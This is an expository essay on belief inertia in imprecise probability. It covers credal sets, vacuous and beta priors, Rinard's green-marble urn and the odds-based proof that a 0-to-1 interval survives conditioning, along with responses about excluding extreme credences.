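# Belief Inertia: Learning from Maximally Imprecise Priors

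## How sets of probabilities represent ignorance

Imprecise probability models represent a person's opinions with a set of probability functions, whereas the standard Bayesian model uses only one. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers use these sets to represent ignorance, among other things. The less someone knows about a question, the more functions belong in her set. If she knows nothing at all, the probabilities that these functions assign to an answer cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Belief inertia is the objection that if she starts with this full range, it can stay just as wide however much clearly relevant evidence she gets.

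The usual example is a coin toss. A woman has no idea which way the coin is biased, or how strongly. She sees no reason to rule out any chance of heads, so her credence (degree of belief) that the next toss will land heads covers the whole range from 0 to 1. She tosses the coin a thousand times and gets 500 heads. Nearly anyone would now say the coin is close to fair. But if she updates her set of probabilities in the standard way, her credence in heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1, and a million more tosses would not change that.

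Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* adapts the case from James Joyce, a philosopher who defends the set-based model and accepts this consequence of it. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", Joyce wrote in 2010. He reasoned that learning requires prior views about how data should change one's opinion, and the woman has no settled views of that kind. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) recounts that the philosopher Isaac Levi noticed the problem in 1980, and that Peter Walley, whose 1991 book was the first systematic book-length treatment of imprecise probability, also knew of it.

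### Members, bounds and updating

In the standard model, an agent (anyone who holds beliefs) has a single function p, which assigns every proposition a number between 0 and 1, called her credence in it. If two propositions can't both be true, her credence that one or the other is true is the sum of her credences in each. When she learns E, her new credence in any proposition X is p(X and E) divided by p(E). The set-based model allows more than one function, each of which follows these same rules. Together the functions form her credal set, and each function is a member of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has a definite opinion on everything and the committee as a whole represents what the agent believes.

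The lower probability of X is the lowest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (If the members' values approach a bound without reaching it, the bound is used.) The credence interval runs from the lower probability to the upper. Walley interpreted both ends as betting prices for a ticket that pays 1 if X is true and nothing otherwise. The agent will buy the ticket at any price below the lower probability and sell it at any price above the upper probability. At prices in between, she has no commitment either way. An agent whose interval is 0 to 1 will neither buy nor sell at any price between 0 and 1.

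The standard update rule, generalised conditioning, conditions every member of the credal set on the evidence and drops those that gave the evidence probability zero. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the set has just three members, which give "two-headed" the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. If a toss lands heads, these become 0, 2/3 and 1. The evidence favours "two-headed" without ruling out "fair", and the interval still runs from 0 to 1. If the toss lands tails instead, the third member is dropped because it gave tails probability zero, and the remaining two agree that the coin is fair. Evidence that refutes a hypothesis outright can therefore close an interval in one step.

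On the usual reading, which Vallinder adopts, a claim about what an agent with a credal set believes is true only if it holds for every member of the set. She is more confident in X than in Y if every member assigns X a higher probability. If the members disagree, there is no fact about which she thinks is likelier. Daniel Ellsberg described an example in 1961. An urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every member assigns red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, as do those for yellow. The agent is therefore not more confident in red than in blue, nor in blue than in red, nor equally confident in both. But she is more confident in "not red" than in "red", because every member assigns "blue or yellow" exactly 2/3. This can't be inferred from the separate intervals for blue and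 yellow. The intervals only summarize the credal set, and two agents can have the same interval for a proposition but different credal sets.

### The beta prior

To say anything exact about the thousand tosses one needs members that respond to tosses, and writers on the problem mostly use beta priors. Such a member spreads its probability over the possible chances of heads, and its credence in heads on the next toss is the average of those chances, weighted by that spread. Two numbers fix the shape of the spread. The mean m, somewhere between 0 and 1, is the credence in heads before any toss. The prior strength s, any positive number, governs how far data move that credence. In symbols, the density at a chance x is proportional to

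x^(sm − 1) · (1 − x)^(s(1 − m) − 1).

After h heads in n tosses, the credence that the next toss lands heads is

(s·m + h) / (s + n).

The strength s can be thought of as a number of imaginary tosses, of which s·m came up heads. The agent adds the real tosses to the imaginary ones and takes the overall proportion of heads. This proportion is a weighted average of the observed frequency h/n, with weight n/(s + n), and the starting value m, with weight s/(s + n). Updating gives another beta prior, now of strength s + n, so each further toss moves the estimate less.

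Two members that both start at m = 0.9 can respond very differently to the same 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If s = 10, the credence becomes (9 + 500)/1,010, or about 0.504. If s = 1,000,000, it becomes 900,500/1,001,000, which is just under 0.9. The second member is stubborn, meaning that this evidence hardly moves it. The weight on m shrinks towards zero as n grows, so enough tosses would move either member. But if half the tosses landed heads, the first would come down to 0.51 after 390 tosses in total and the second after 39 million.

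### Why ignorance gets the whole range

Sets of probabilities are needed because a single probability can't distinguish a coin of unknown bias from one that someone has tested thoroughly and found fair. The obvious credence in heads for the unknown coin is 0.5, which is also the right credence for the tested coin. John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, from the direction in which it points. The evidence about each coin is equally balanced between heads and tails, but there is a great deal of it for the tested coin and none for the unknown one. Credal sets represent this difference by giving the tested coin the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin the interval from 0 to 1.

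Defenders of single probabilities reasonably reply that the two credences respond differently to evidence. A few heads in a row should change the credence about the unknown coin a good deal and the credence about the tested coin hardly at all. In beta terms, both have m = 0.5 but different strengths. This represents the difference between the credences, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not make sense of a preference for betting on the tested coin, because an agent who maximises expected value considers only the 0.5. How much this matters depends on whether one thinks that preference, which many experimental subjects have, is reasonable.

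Sets of probabilities can also represent suspended judgement. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads will find at least one side of a bet on heads acceptable at any price, but someone with no opinion might want to decline both. One measure of how far the evidence leaves X open is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of X and not-X. This is 0 for any single probability function and 1 for the unknown coin.

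0.5 is the obvious neutral probability for a coin toss only because a coin has two sides. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say what neutral probability one should give to the next thing being toothpaste.

Vallinder illustrates Joyce's case for credal sets with three urns, each holding a hundred marbles. For each urn, an agent must decide how confident to be that a marble drawn at random will be black. The first urn holds fifty black marbles and fifty white ones. In the second, every marble is black or white, but the agent does not know the ratio. She knows nothing about the colours of the marbles in the third.

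For the first urn the answer is 0.5, since she knows the chance. For the second, many people would again say 0.5, citing the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. For the third urn, the principle gives 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. Some people have responded by looking for the correct list of possibilities. Joyce argues that even with a correct list, any exact number for the second or third urn amounts to acting on information that the agent does not have. He thinks her beliefs should instead be represented by the set of all credence functions compatible with her evidence.

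That instruction is a form of evidentialism, the view that beliefs should reflect only one's evidence. Evidentialism arguably conflicts with standard Bayesianism, where so much depends on the choice of prior. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, some evidentialists have therefore turned to credal sets. Whether inertia undermines this solution is disputed.

The instruction also has no definite content until "compatible" is defined. In 2010 Roger White, a critic of imprecise credences, offered an account called the chance grounding thesis. Under this thesis, only someone who knows the chance may have an exact credence. Anyone else's credence should spread over all the chances that the evidence leaves open. This gives 0.5 for the first urn and the full range for the second, as Joyce would want.

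Joyce objected that White's thesis is too strong and gave a good counterexample. An urn holds coins of various biases, and for each coin with chance α of heads there is another with chance 1 − α. Someone draws a coin at random. For all the agent knows, its chance of heads could be anything, so the thesis implies that her credence in heads should span the whole interval from 0 to 1. But because the set-up is balanced between heads and tails, her credence should be exactly 0.5.

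Vallinder repairs the thesis by moving the constraint from the chances to the ways of spreading probability over them. On his version, a member belongs in the credal set if and only if it results from averaging the chances under some probability density that satisfies whatever constraints the evidence imposes. In Joyce's urn of paired coins every such density has to be symmetrical about the midpoint, every symmetrical density averages to 0.5, and so the members agree. With the single coin of unknown bias there are no constraints. Any density will do, including one with nearly all its weight next to 0 and another with nearly all its weight next to 1, and the averages fill the whole range. (Joyce leaves out the exact endpoints. Nothing in the objection turns on this.)

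The revised thesis is not a complete theory of evidence, and Vallinder does not offer it as one. His example is a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten a very hot curry with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that the friend will have it tonight is surely too low and 0.9 too high, but nobody judges this by considering chances. Joyce regards even a repaired thesis as the most extreme position open to defenders of credal sets, and thinks they can do without it. But when an agent has no information about a coin, it is hard to see what a more moderate evidentialist could appeal to. If she narrows the interval to between 0.1 and 0.9, she excludes some opinions about the coin and has to explain what in her evidence rules them out.

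### The box factory

There is a separate argument for the whole range, and it starts from symmetry. If someone knows nothing about a question, her credences should not depend on how somebody happens to describe the possibilities. Bas van Fraassen's box factory shows how hard it is to meet this demand with one probability function. The factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres, and the agent knows nothing more about it. How confident should she be that the next box has a side of at most 1 metre? She has no reason to favour lengths up to 1 metre over lengths from 1 to 2, so she answers 1/2. Now describe the same boxes by the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square metres. She has no reason to favour any one of the four square-metre bands over the others, so a face of at most 1 square metre gets 1/4. But a box has a side of at most 1 metre exactly when its face is at most 1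 square metre. She has given two answers to one question. (Volume, which goes up to 8 cubic metres, would give her a third, 1/8.)

Bradley points out that the demands in this puzzle are of different kinds. The agent has a positive reason, from geometry, to treat "side at most 1 metre" and "face at most 1 square metre" alike, but she has only the lack of any contrary reason for treating the two bands of length alike. One popular solution is to pick length or area as the basic quantity, apply indifference to that, and calculate the rest, on the ground that the way the problem was presented to the agent is part of her evidence. This produces a number, but it also means that two people who hear about the same factory, one in metres and the other in square metres, ought to disagree about the boxes. A credal set that gives the event 0 to 1 under every description avoids both the choice of a basic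 quantity and the disagreement.

De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, say the problem comes from confusing symmetry of evidence with evidence of symmetry. Suppose one gamble on a coin pays a euro on heads and costs a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. An agent who knows that the coin is symmetrical has a reason to be indifferent between the gambles. An agent who knows nothing about the coin is undecided, because she has no reason to prefer either. A single probability function that treats heads and tails alike must assign 1/2 to each, so it cannot distinguish these two agents, but credal sets can. Every member of the first agent's set must stay the same when heads and tails are swapped, which de Cooman and Miranda call strong invariance. The second agent's set need only stay the same as a whole, so that a member confident of heads has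 a counterpart just as confident of tails (weak invariance).

How wide weak invariance makes the set depends on which transformations of the possibilities it covers. To single out the vacuous prior, the set of all probability functions over the propositions in question, de Cooman and Miranda require invariance under all transformations, including those that merge several possibilities into one. Invariance under relabelling is not enough, though people sometimes say it is, because swapping names also leaves the uniform distribution and many sets in between unchanged. For a die, any model that gives all six faces the same lower probability, anywhere from 0 to 1/6, treats the faces alike.

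To prove the theorem, suppose the possible colours are black, white and red, and consider the transformation that sends all three to black. It turns any member of a credal set into the function that assigns probability 1 to black, so an invariant set must contain that function. By the same reasoning, it must contain the functions that assign probability 1 to white and to red. The theorem concerns credal sets that contain all mixtures of their members, and every probability function is a mixture of these three, so the set must contain every probability function. Strong invariance under all transformations would be absurd, since each member would have to assign probability 1 to both black and white.

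Requiring an ignorant person to merge possibilities may seem strange. De Cooman and Miranda take a more intuitive argument for the same result from Walley. It keeps the ordinary symmetry between names and adds that the lower probability of black should not depend on how many other colours are listed. If k colours are listed and each has the same lower probability, that probability can be at most 1/k, because the total cannot exceed 1. Since the list can be arbitrarily long, the lower probability of black is 0, however many colour words English has.

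### Complete ignorance and near-ignorance

The symmetry argument is sound for someone who knows nothing about the possibilities, including how they bear on each other, but hardly anyone is that ignorant. Bradley asks what credence a person should have in B on learning A, if all she knows is that A and B are two propositions. The question has no sensible answer. Bradley thinks the vacuous prior is the right model of her state, and that her failure to learn under it is no defect. If she then hears that A and B are heads on the first and second toss of one coin, she knows a good deal about how A bears on B, even though she still knows nothing about the coin's bias.

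The vacuous prior includes functions that no one would want to reason with. Bradley calls one sort anti-inductive. For example, suppose a function gives two heads probability 0.005, two tails 0.005, and each of the two mixed sequences 0.495. It gives heads 1/2 on either toss, but after heads on the first toss, it gives heads on the second 0.01. Another function gives all possible sequences of tosses the same probability. This makes the tosses independent, so after a hundred heads in a row the probability of another is still 1/2. This function is a single precise prior and highly symmetrical, yet observed tosses never change its probabilities for later ones, which suggests that symmetry and learning conflict even without credal sets.

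A near-ignorance prior leaves such functions out and still spans 0 to 1 for each single outcome. One example is the set of all beta priors, with every mean between 0 and 1 and every positive strength. Under each of these priors the tosses are exchangeable, which means that the order of the observations does not matter. The interval for heads on the next toss is 0 to 1, the same as with the vacuous prior. For one head and one tail in the next two tosses, the vacuous prior still gives 0 to 1, but no beta prior gives more than 1/2. If the chance of heads is x, the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2, reached at x = 1/2, and each beta prior's probability is an average of such values. (For the beta prior with mean m and strength s, it is 2m(1 − m)·s/(s + 1).) So an agent with the near-ignorance prior does have an opinion about the next two tosses, which is that they are at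 least as likely to match as to differ.

The bound depends on the tosses being part of an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever. The anti-inductive function above also ignores the order of its two tosses, and it gives one head and one tail a probability of 0.99, but it cannot be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence.

With the beta priors, the agent has ruled out the perverse members. Each remaining member will approach the coin's true chance of heads if the tosses continue long enough. But her interval for heads after the thousand tosses is still 0 to 1, because she has set no upper limit on s.

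## Testing whether a credence of 0 to 1 can move

*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) produces inertia with one urn and two hypotheses, so inertia does not depend on beta priors or on a coin. The agent knows that the urn either contains only green marbles (H1) or is one-tenth green (H2), and she has no information about which. On the view that Rinard opposes, her credence in H1 should therefore run from 0 to 1. Someone then draws marbles at random with replacement, and every marble drawn is green.

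The members of her credal set disagree about how likely H1 was to begin with, but they agree about what a green marble means. If H1 is true, the chance of drawing one is 1, and if H2 is true, it is 1/10. So a member that gave H1 a credence of x before the first draw gives it

x / (x + (1 − x)/10)

afterwards. The pattern is easier to see in odds. The odds on H1 are x/(1 − x), the credence in H1 divided by the credence in H2, and each green marble multiplies them by 10. After k green marbles, they are 10^k times what they were. The table follows four members through nine draws.

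| Starting credence in H1 | After 1 green marble | After 3 | After 6 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.092 | 0.910 | 0.9999 | 0.9999999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If the set contained only these four members, nine green marbles would raise the bottom of the agent's interval from one in a billion to 1/2. But there is no lowest starting credence above 0. A member that reaches 1/2 after k green marbles started at odds of 1 to 10^k, or a credence of 1/(1 + 10^k), and every member that started lower is still below 1/2. Rinard imagines drawing four billion green marbles in a row. The member that reaches 1/2 after that many draws started at a number with about four billion zeros after the decimal point, which is still above 0.

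Rinard says that someone who has seen four billion green marbles and nothing else should be fairly confident of H1, and at the very least more confident of H1 than of H2. On the usual reading of credal sets, she is more confident of H1 only if every member of her set gives H1 more than 1/2, and infinitely many do not. Rinard assumes this reading, and claims only that anyone who accepts it must give up the interval from 0 to 1. The agent's predictions do not improve either. A member with credence x in H1 gives the next marble a probability of 0.1 + 0.9x of being green, so her credence in another green marble runs from 0.1 to 1 both before the first draw and after the four-billionth.

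This case is harder to accept than the coin in one respect. Joyce attributed inertia to the agent's lack of settled views about how data should change her opinion, but Rinard's agent knows exactly how the draws bear on the two hypotheses. Vallinder suggests that an agent regards evidence as favouring a proposition if every member's credence in the proposition would rise on learning it. Rinard's agent meets this condition at every draw, if we leave out the members at exactly 0 and 1, which cannot move. She therefore regards each green marble as evidence for H1, yet her opinion about H1 is no more definite after four billion of them than it was at the start.

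### The general proof

The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true divided by its probability if H2 is true. In the urn, L is 10 for each green marble. Whatever the two hypotheses are, updating multiplies a member's odds on H1 by L.

Suppose L is finite and greater than 0, and the members' credences in H1 fill the open interval from 0 to 1, which leaves out the endpoints. Their odds then fill the whole range of positive numbers. Multiplying a positive number by L gives another positive number, so no member leaves the range. No value in the range goes missing either, because a member reaches the odds t if it started at t/L. In terms of credences, the member that ends at r started at

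r / (r + L(1 − r)),

which lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever r does. Conditioning therefore maps the open interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. Each member has a new credence, and another member has taken over its old one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the result for the closed interval, which includes the endpoints. Its proof starts from the formula for the new credence in H1,

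p₁x / (p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the evidence under H1 and H2. This is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it varies continuously in between, so it takes every value from 0 to 1. The proof is correct, but it may suggest that the trouble comes from the members at the two ends, which are certain of H1 or of H2 and can never change. An obvious remedy would be to exclude them. The argument from odds shows that this does nothing, since it never uses them. Rinard makes the same point about the urn.

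More evidence does not help, because likelihood ratios multiply. If a thousand pieces of evidence each have a finite, positive ratio, their combined ratio is also finite and positive, so the proof applies to them as it does to a single observation.

The interval stays at 0 to 1 even if L differs between members, provided that every member's ratio is between, say, one in a million and a million. A member whose odds on H1 start at one in a trillion then ends with odds of at most one in a million, and this maximum approaches 0 as the starting odds do. The lower probability of H1 is therefore still 0, and by the same reasoning its upper probability is still 1. The lower probability could rise above 0 only if the likelihood ratios grew without limit as the members' starting odds approached 0.

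The proof also supplies a test that works for other credal sets. Choose some value that the evidence ought to have ruled out, work backwards to the starting point that would lead to it, and check whether the set contains a member that starts there. Take the set of all beta priors and a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Could a member still give heads 0.9 on the next toss? A member with mean m and prior strength s does so if

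m = (0.9(s + 1,000) − 500) / s.

This mean is below 1, and so possible, whenever s is greater than 4,000. For example, if s = 10,000, then m = 0.94, and (9,400 + 500)/11,000 = 0.9. After a million tosses, half of them heads, s would have to exceed 4 million, and the set also contains members with s that large. The same calculation works for any other value between 0 and 1, so the set fails the test for any record of tosses.

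A credal set is inert if it contains an inert subset. Generalised conditioning updates each member separately, so adding members can add values to the updated interval but cannot remove any. Bradley's doctoral thesis treats this as a general condition on updating: if one credal set includes another, it should still include it after both are updated on the same evidence. An agent therefore cannot remove inertia by adding members to her set, however sensible they are. She has to exclude some members or change the update rule.

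### Convergence, one member at a time

The regular members of the credal set, those that give neither hypothesis probability 0, do respond to the marbles. If H1 is true and the draws continue, every regular member's credence in H1 approaches 1. A member that starts at 1 in 100 passes 0.99 at the fourth green marble, one that starts at 1 in a million passes it at the eighth, and one that starts at 10^−100 passes it at the 102nd.

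So for each regular member, some number of draws will bring it above 0.99. But no single number of draws will do this for all of them, because the number needed grows without limit as the starting credence gets closer to 0. Convergence here is pointwise, meaning that the sample size needed can depend on the member. It is not uniform, which would require a single sample size that brings every member within the chosen distance of the truth. The most extreme members set the ends of a credence interval, so the interval closes in on the truth only if convergence is uniform.

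With the coin, too, the number of tosses needed to bring a beta prior down from 0.9 to 0.51, if half the tosses land heads, is proportional to its prior strength. This set has no upper limit on prior strength, so it has none on the number of tosses either. Every beta prior has what Bradley calls almost sure correctness in the limit, meaning that, with probability 1, its credence in heads approaches the true chance as the tosses continue. The lower and upper probabilities of the set of all beta priors do not have this property. Even for a single prior, this convergence assumes that the coin's chance of heads stays the same from toss to toss, so that the observed frequency approaches it.

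Some formulations of the objection do not distinguish the two kinds of recalcitrant member. Elkin's thesis, which defends the vacuous prior as a model of ignorance, quotes Yann Benétreau-Dupin's 2015 complaint that the prior contains distributions that need an "unreasonably large—or even infinite—number" of updates before they change significantly. Benétreau-Dupin called these distributions dogmatic and concluded that the whole set was dogmatic too. No number of updates can move the members at exactly 0 or 1. If we remove them, every remaining member in the urn case needs only a finite number, so none is dogmatic in the strict sense. The set still cannot learn, so its failure is not a failure of any one member, and we cannot detect it by checking whether each member can learn.

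Vallinder thinks this makes inertia worse for credal sets than for single probability functions. A person with one very strong beta prior will eventually get close to the right answer, though it may take extremely long, whereas an agent with the whole set never will. This is true, but the advantage may be small in practice. Someone whose prior has a strength of a trillion will learn almost nothing about a coin from a lifetime of tossing it. The person with a single prior is better off mainly because she can choose one of reasonable strength, while an agent who must include every beta prior cannot.

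The urn example also weakens one of the main reasons for using credal sets. Sets were supposed to represent how much evidence an agent has, with a narrow interval for the well-tested coin and a wide one for the unknown coin. In the urn, the members' probabilities for H1 and H2 form exactly the same set after four billion draws as before the first. If the width of the interval measured the weight of the evidence, the agent would still have no evidence after all those draws.

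### Members that reverse the evidence

In the urn case, every regular member moves in the right direction, and inertia arises only because some start too far away. A fully vacuous prior for coin tosses has a second source of inertia, because it also includes anti-inductive functions, which move in the wrong direction by making tails more probable after heads.

Bradley's two-toss example has one adjustable number, ε. The function gives "two heads" and "two tails" a probability of ε/2 each, and gives each of the two mixed sequences (1 − ε)/2. Whatever ε is, heads has probability 1/2 on either toss. But once the first toss has landed heads, the probability of heads on the second is

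(ε/2) / (ε/2 + (1 − ε)/2) = ε.

The function described earlier has ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.99, one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.99.

Suppose the credal set contains all these functions, for every ε between 0 and 1. Before any toss, every member assigns 1/2 to heads on the second toss, so the agent's credence is exactly 1/2. After she sees the first toss land heads, her credence in heads on the second runs from 0 to 1. When learning something widens an interval like this, the literature calls it dilation. No member started with an extreme credence about either toss, and none was resistant to evidence. The agent has no opinion about the second toss after a single observation only because the members differed over how one toss bears on the next.

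The same construction works for longer records. For any sequence of a thousand tosses and any r between 0 and 1, the vacuous prior contains a function that treats the first thousand tosses as those of a fair coin. It then gives heads on the next toss probability r after that sequence, 1 − r after its mirror image (with heads and tails exchanged), and 1/2 after every other sequence. Before any tosses are observed, this function gives heads probability 1/2 on each of the 1,001 tosses. The agent may therefore exclude every function that initially gives heads on any single toss a probability other than 1/2, but since r can be anything, her interval for heads on the next toss will still run from 0 to 1 after any record of a thousand tosses.

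Anti-inductive functions can be reasonable. If the two "tosses" were really draws without replacement from a pair of cards, one red and one black, then a red card on the first draw would make red impossible on the second, and the function with ε = 0 would be correct. Such a function is unreasonable for a coin, but the vacuous prior includes it because that prior contains no information about which situation the agent is in.

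An agent who knows that she is watching repeated tosses of one coin can reasonably treat them as part of an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever, which excludes the anti-inductive members of her credal set. A strict evidentialist may find this harder. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* points out that evidentialists were attracted to credal sets partly because they made such assumptions about the tosses unnecessary. Even for an agent who does assume exchangeability, the assumption removes only this second source of inertia, because the set of all beta priors is inert even though each of them treats the tosses as exchangeable.

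### Evidence that does narrow the interval

The general proof required L to be finite and greater than 0. If a single white marble comes out of Rinard's urn, L is 0, and the agent's credence in H1 drops to 0 in one step, just as a toss of tails refuted "two-headed". Evidence that entails H1 raises the credence to 1 in one step.

Suppose that the urn holds a hundred marbles, drawn without replacement, and that exactly ten are green if H2 is true. Under H2, the probability of drawing ten green marbles in a row is then about 1 in 17 trillion. Such a run is overwhelming evidence by any ordinary standard, yet the agent's credence in H1 still runs from 0 to 1 after she sees it. An eleventh green marble is impossible under H2, so drawing one moves her credence in H1 to exactly 1. An agent in this condition can refute a hypothesis, or prove one by refuting its rivals, but she cannot gradually come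 to think it more probable.

She can also narrow an interval by learning about a chance. If she learns that a coin's chance of heads is 0.3, every member that follows the principal principle (the rule that credences should match known chances) assigns heads a credence of 0.3. If she learns only that the chance lies between 0.2 and 0.4, every member moves into that range. Vallinder includes both cases among his exceptions.

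This is consistent with the general proof, even though being told a chance neither entails that the coin will land heads nor rules it out, because the members have very different likelihood ratios for this evidence. For a member to arrive at 0.3, its odds on heads must become 3 to 7, wherever they started. A member that began with a credence of 0.9 in heads has a likelihood ratio of 1/21, so the news counts heavily against heads. For a member that began at one in a million, the ratio is 428,571 in favour of heads. The closer a member started to 0, the larger its ratio, with no upper limit, which is what raising the bottom of an interval from 0 requires. A record of 300 heads in 1,000 tosses does not have the same effect, because it makes a chance near 0.3 more probable for many members but does not establish that the chance is near 0.3.

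Vallinder argues that someone who starts with a credence of 0 to 1 in every contingent proposition would hardly ever learn a chance outright. One way to learn a chance is to infer it from physical symmetry, as when a coin has the same density throughout. But she would also need to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference, and her credences in the physical theories that imply this run from 0 to 1 as well. She also can't simply adopt an expert's credence. If the expert reached it by reasoning beyond the evidence, it was unjustified by the agent's own standards, and in any case she has no opinion about whether the person is an expert. Textbook problems give the chances at the outset, which makes this exception to belief inertia look more useful than it is.

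In one further case the interval can lose its endpoints without getting any narrower. Suppose every member of the credal set treats the tosses of a coin as independent. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes in a footnote that if the first toss lands heads, the agent drops the members that gave heads probability 0, and her credence in heads on a later toss then excludes 0 but still includes 1. Strictly, each member must also give heads the same probability on every toss, since otherwise a member could give heads 1/2 on the first toss and 0 on the thousandth. If the second toss lands tails, 1 is excluded too. Later tosses change nothing, because members that treat the tosses as independent, with a fixed probability of heads, never revise their predictions. The lower probability of heads is 0 throughout, because even after the members that gave heads exactly 0 are dropped,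 others remain that give it probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. This case is therefore an exception to the claim that the values stay exactly the same, but the agent has learned only that heads and tails are both possible.

### Early accounts of the problem

Levi discussed the problem in chapter 13 of *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). His theory allowed a credal set to change in ways that do not come from evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains, Levi separated an agent's full beliefs from her confirmational commitment, the rule that determines which credal set goes with which full beliefs. He held that either could change without the other. An agent whose interval is stuck might therefore adopt a different commitment. She would still need a reason to do so, and the marbles alone would not provide one if she judged them by the old commitment.

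Walley raised the matter in 1991 and was not troubled by it. He called vacuous priors "rather trivial models", which he thought suited complete ignorance because it is a rather trivial state. He did not expect them to be much use in practical statistics, but he thought that priors close to vacuous, which make nearly minimal claims, could lead to reasonable conclusions.

Brian Weatherson, in 2007, and Joyce, in 2010, also noted that an agent who starts with the full range cannot learn in cases like these. Both had defended the full range, as had Walley, so for some time the problem was best known to people who thought the prior was right anyway. The name "belief inertia" came later. Vallinder credits it to Bradley, whose thesis describes the problem as less discussed than dilation. Lyon (2017) calls it "the so-called inductive learning problem".

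Rinard used the urn to argue that the full range is never a rational response to a lack of evidence. She also had a separate argument from comparisons of confidence, but the urn alone would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks that four billion green marbles should affect the agent's credence. Excluding only 0 and 1 from the range makes no difference, so she concluded that the credence must stay some distance from both.

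## Excluding extreme credences, and why that is not enough

Rinard also gives a reason unrelated to learning for keeping credences away from 0 and 1. In the example, Candace is certain that an urn, GREEN, contains only green marbles, but she has no information about the colours in a second urn, MYSTERY. Someone will draw one marble at random from each. Candace should be certain, or very nearly certain, that the marble from GREEN will be green. She should be nowhere near certain that the marble from MYSTERY will be green, since for all she knows that urn contains no green marbles. So, Rinard argues, she should be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY.

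On the usual reading of credal sets, every member must then assign a higher probability to drawing a green marble from GREEN than to drawing one from MYSTERY. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, no member can assign probability 1 to drawing a green marble from MYSTERY. Her credence in that proposition therefore can't be the closed interval [0, 1]. Weatherson had recommended that interval to an agent with no empirical information, for every proposition that is not certain a priori. Such an agent doesn't know of an urn that holds only green marbles, but Rinard can make the same comparison with a simple tautology in place of the claim about GREEN.

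The natural response is to exclude the endpoints, and the comparison with GREEN does not rule this out. Two propositions can have the same open interval even though every credence function in the set ranks one above the other. Suppose the set consists of one member for each x strictly between 0 and 1, which gives P probability x and Q probability x². Every member then ranks P above Q, yet the values for each proposition fill the open interval from 0 to 1.

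Rinard therefore adds a third urn, GREENEXCEPT. Candace knows that it holds a million marbles, one white and the rest green, so every member assigns green from this urn a probability of 0.999999. She is far less confident of drawing green from MYSTERY, so every member must assign that a probability below 0.999999, which excludes infinitely many values just below 1. Comparing MYSTERY with an urn that has one green marble in a million likewise excludes the values just above 0.

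A defender of the full range might say that Candace is "nowhere near certain" about MYSTERY only in the sense that she has not settled on being near certain, and that the full range already represents this. But Rinard mentions a preference that makes this reply hard to defend. Candace should clearly prefer a gift of $10,000 if the marble from GREEN is green to the same gift if the marble from MYSTERY is green. The defender can explain this preference, because the second gift has a lower expected value than the first on almost every member of her set and a higher one on none. The explanation fails if we replace GREEN with GREENEXCEPT, which has one white marble in a million, because the MYSTERY gift then has the higher expected value on members that give green from MYSTERY more than 0.999999. An agent with the open interval thus has no settled preference between a gift that depends on GREENEXCEPT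 and one that depends on an urn she knows nothing about, which is very hard to accept.

Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, independently reached a similar conclusion. She imagines someone who comes into existence with nothing in front of her but a picture of an elephant, and who wonders whether at least seventeen elephants exist. This person really does have too little evidence, whereas many of the usual examples, in Schoenfield's view, involve plenty of evidence that is complicated. Even so, a fully rational agent would be more confident that there are at least seventeen four-legged creatures than that there are at least seventeen elephants. Schoenfield suggests that the agent's credence might be 0.4 to 0.5 for the four-legged creatures and 0.2 to 0.3 for the elephants.

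Rinard argues more generally that if Q entails P but P does not entail Q, an agent without empirical evidence should be more confident of P. Every member of her credal set must then give P a higher probability than Q, so none can give P a probability of 0, and P and Q can't both have the closed interval. This argument is weaker than the one about urns because it doesn't rule out the open interval. If P is the claim about four-legged creatures and Q the claim about elephants, each member can give P a probability of x and Q a probability of x², with x ranging over the open interval. Joyce could add that the comparison is a feature of the whole credal set and need not appear in the intervals. Schoenfield anticipates this reply and rejects it because she thinks we should be able to describe someone's attitude to a single proposition without describing her whole credal set, partly because we defer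 to experts on particular questions and rarely know everything else they think.

Rinard also answers the argument that made the full range attractive, which is that if the proportion of green marbles in MYSTERY could be anything, some member should match each possible proportion. Dropping every member that gives green a probability above 0.999999 does not rule out an urn with such a high proportion of green marbles. A member rules out such an urn only if it gives that hypothesis zero probability. A member that spreads its probability evenly over all the proportions gives green a probability of 1/2 and still gives positive probability to almost every marble being green.

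### Where to put the ends

If the interval for MYSTERY should stop short of 0 and 1, any exact endpoint seems arbitrary. Rinard compares this with deciding where red begins on the colour spectrum. Some shades are clearly red and some clearly are not, but there is no first borderline shade. Similarly, 0.00000001 is clearly not Candace's credence in green from MYSTERY, but there is no lowest number that might be. Letting some numbers belong to the set more fully than others does not solve the problem, because one would still have to say which is the lowest number that belongs to any degree.

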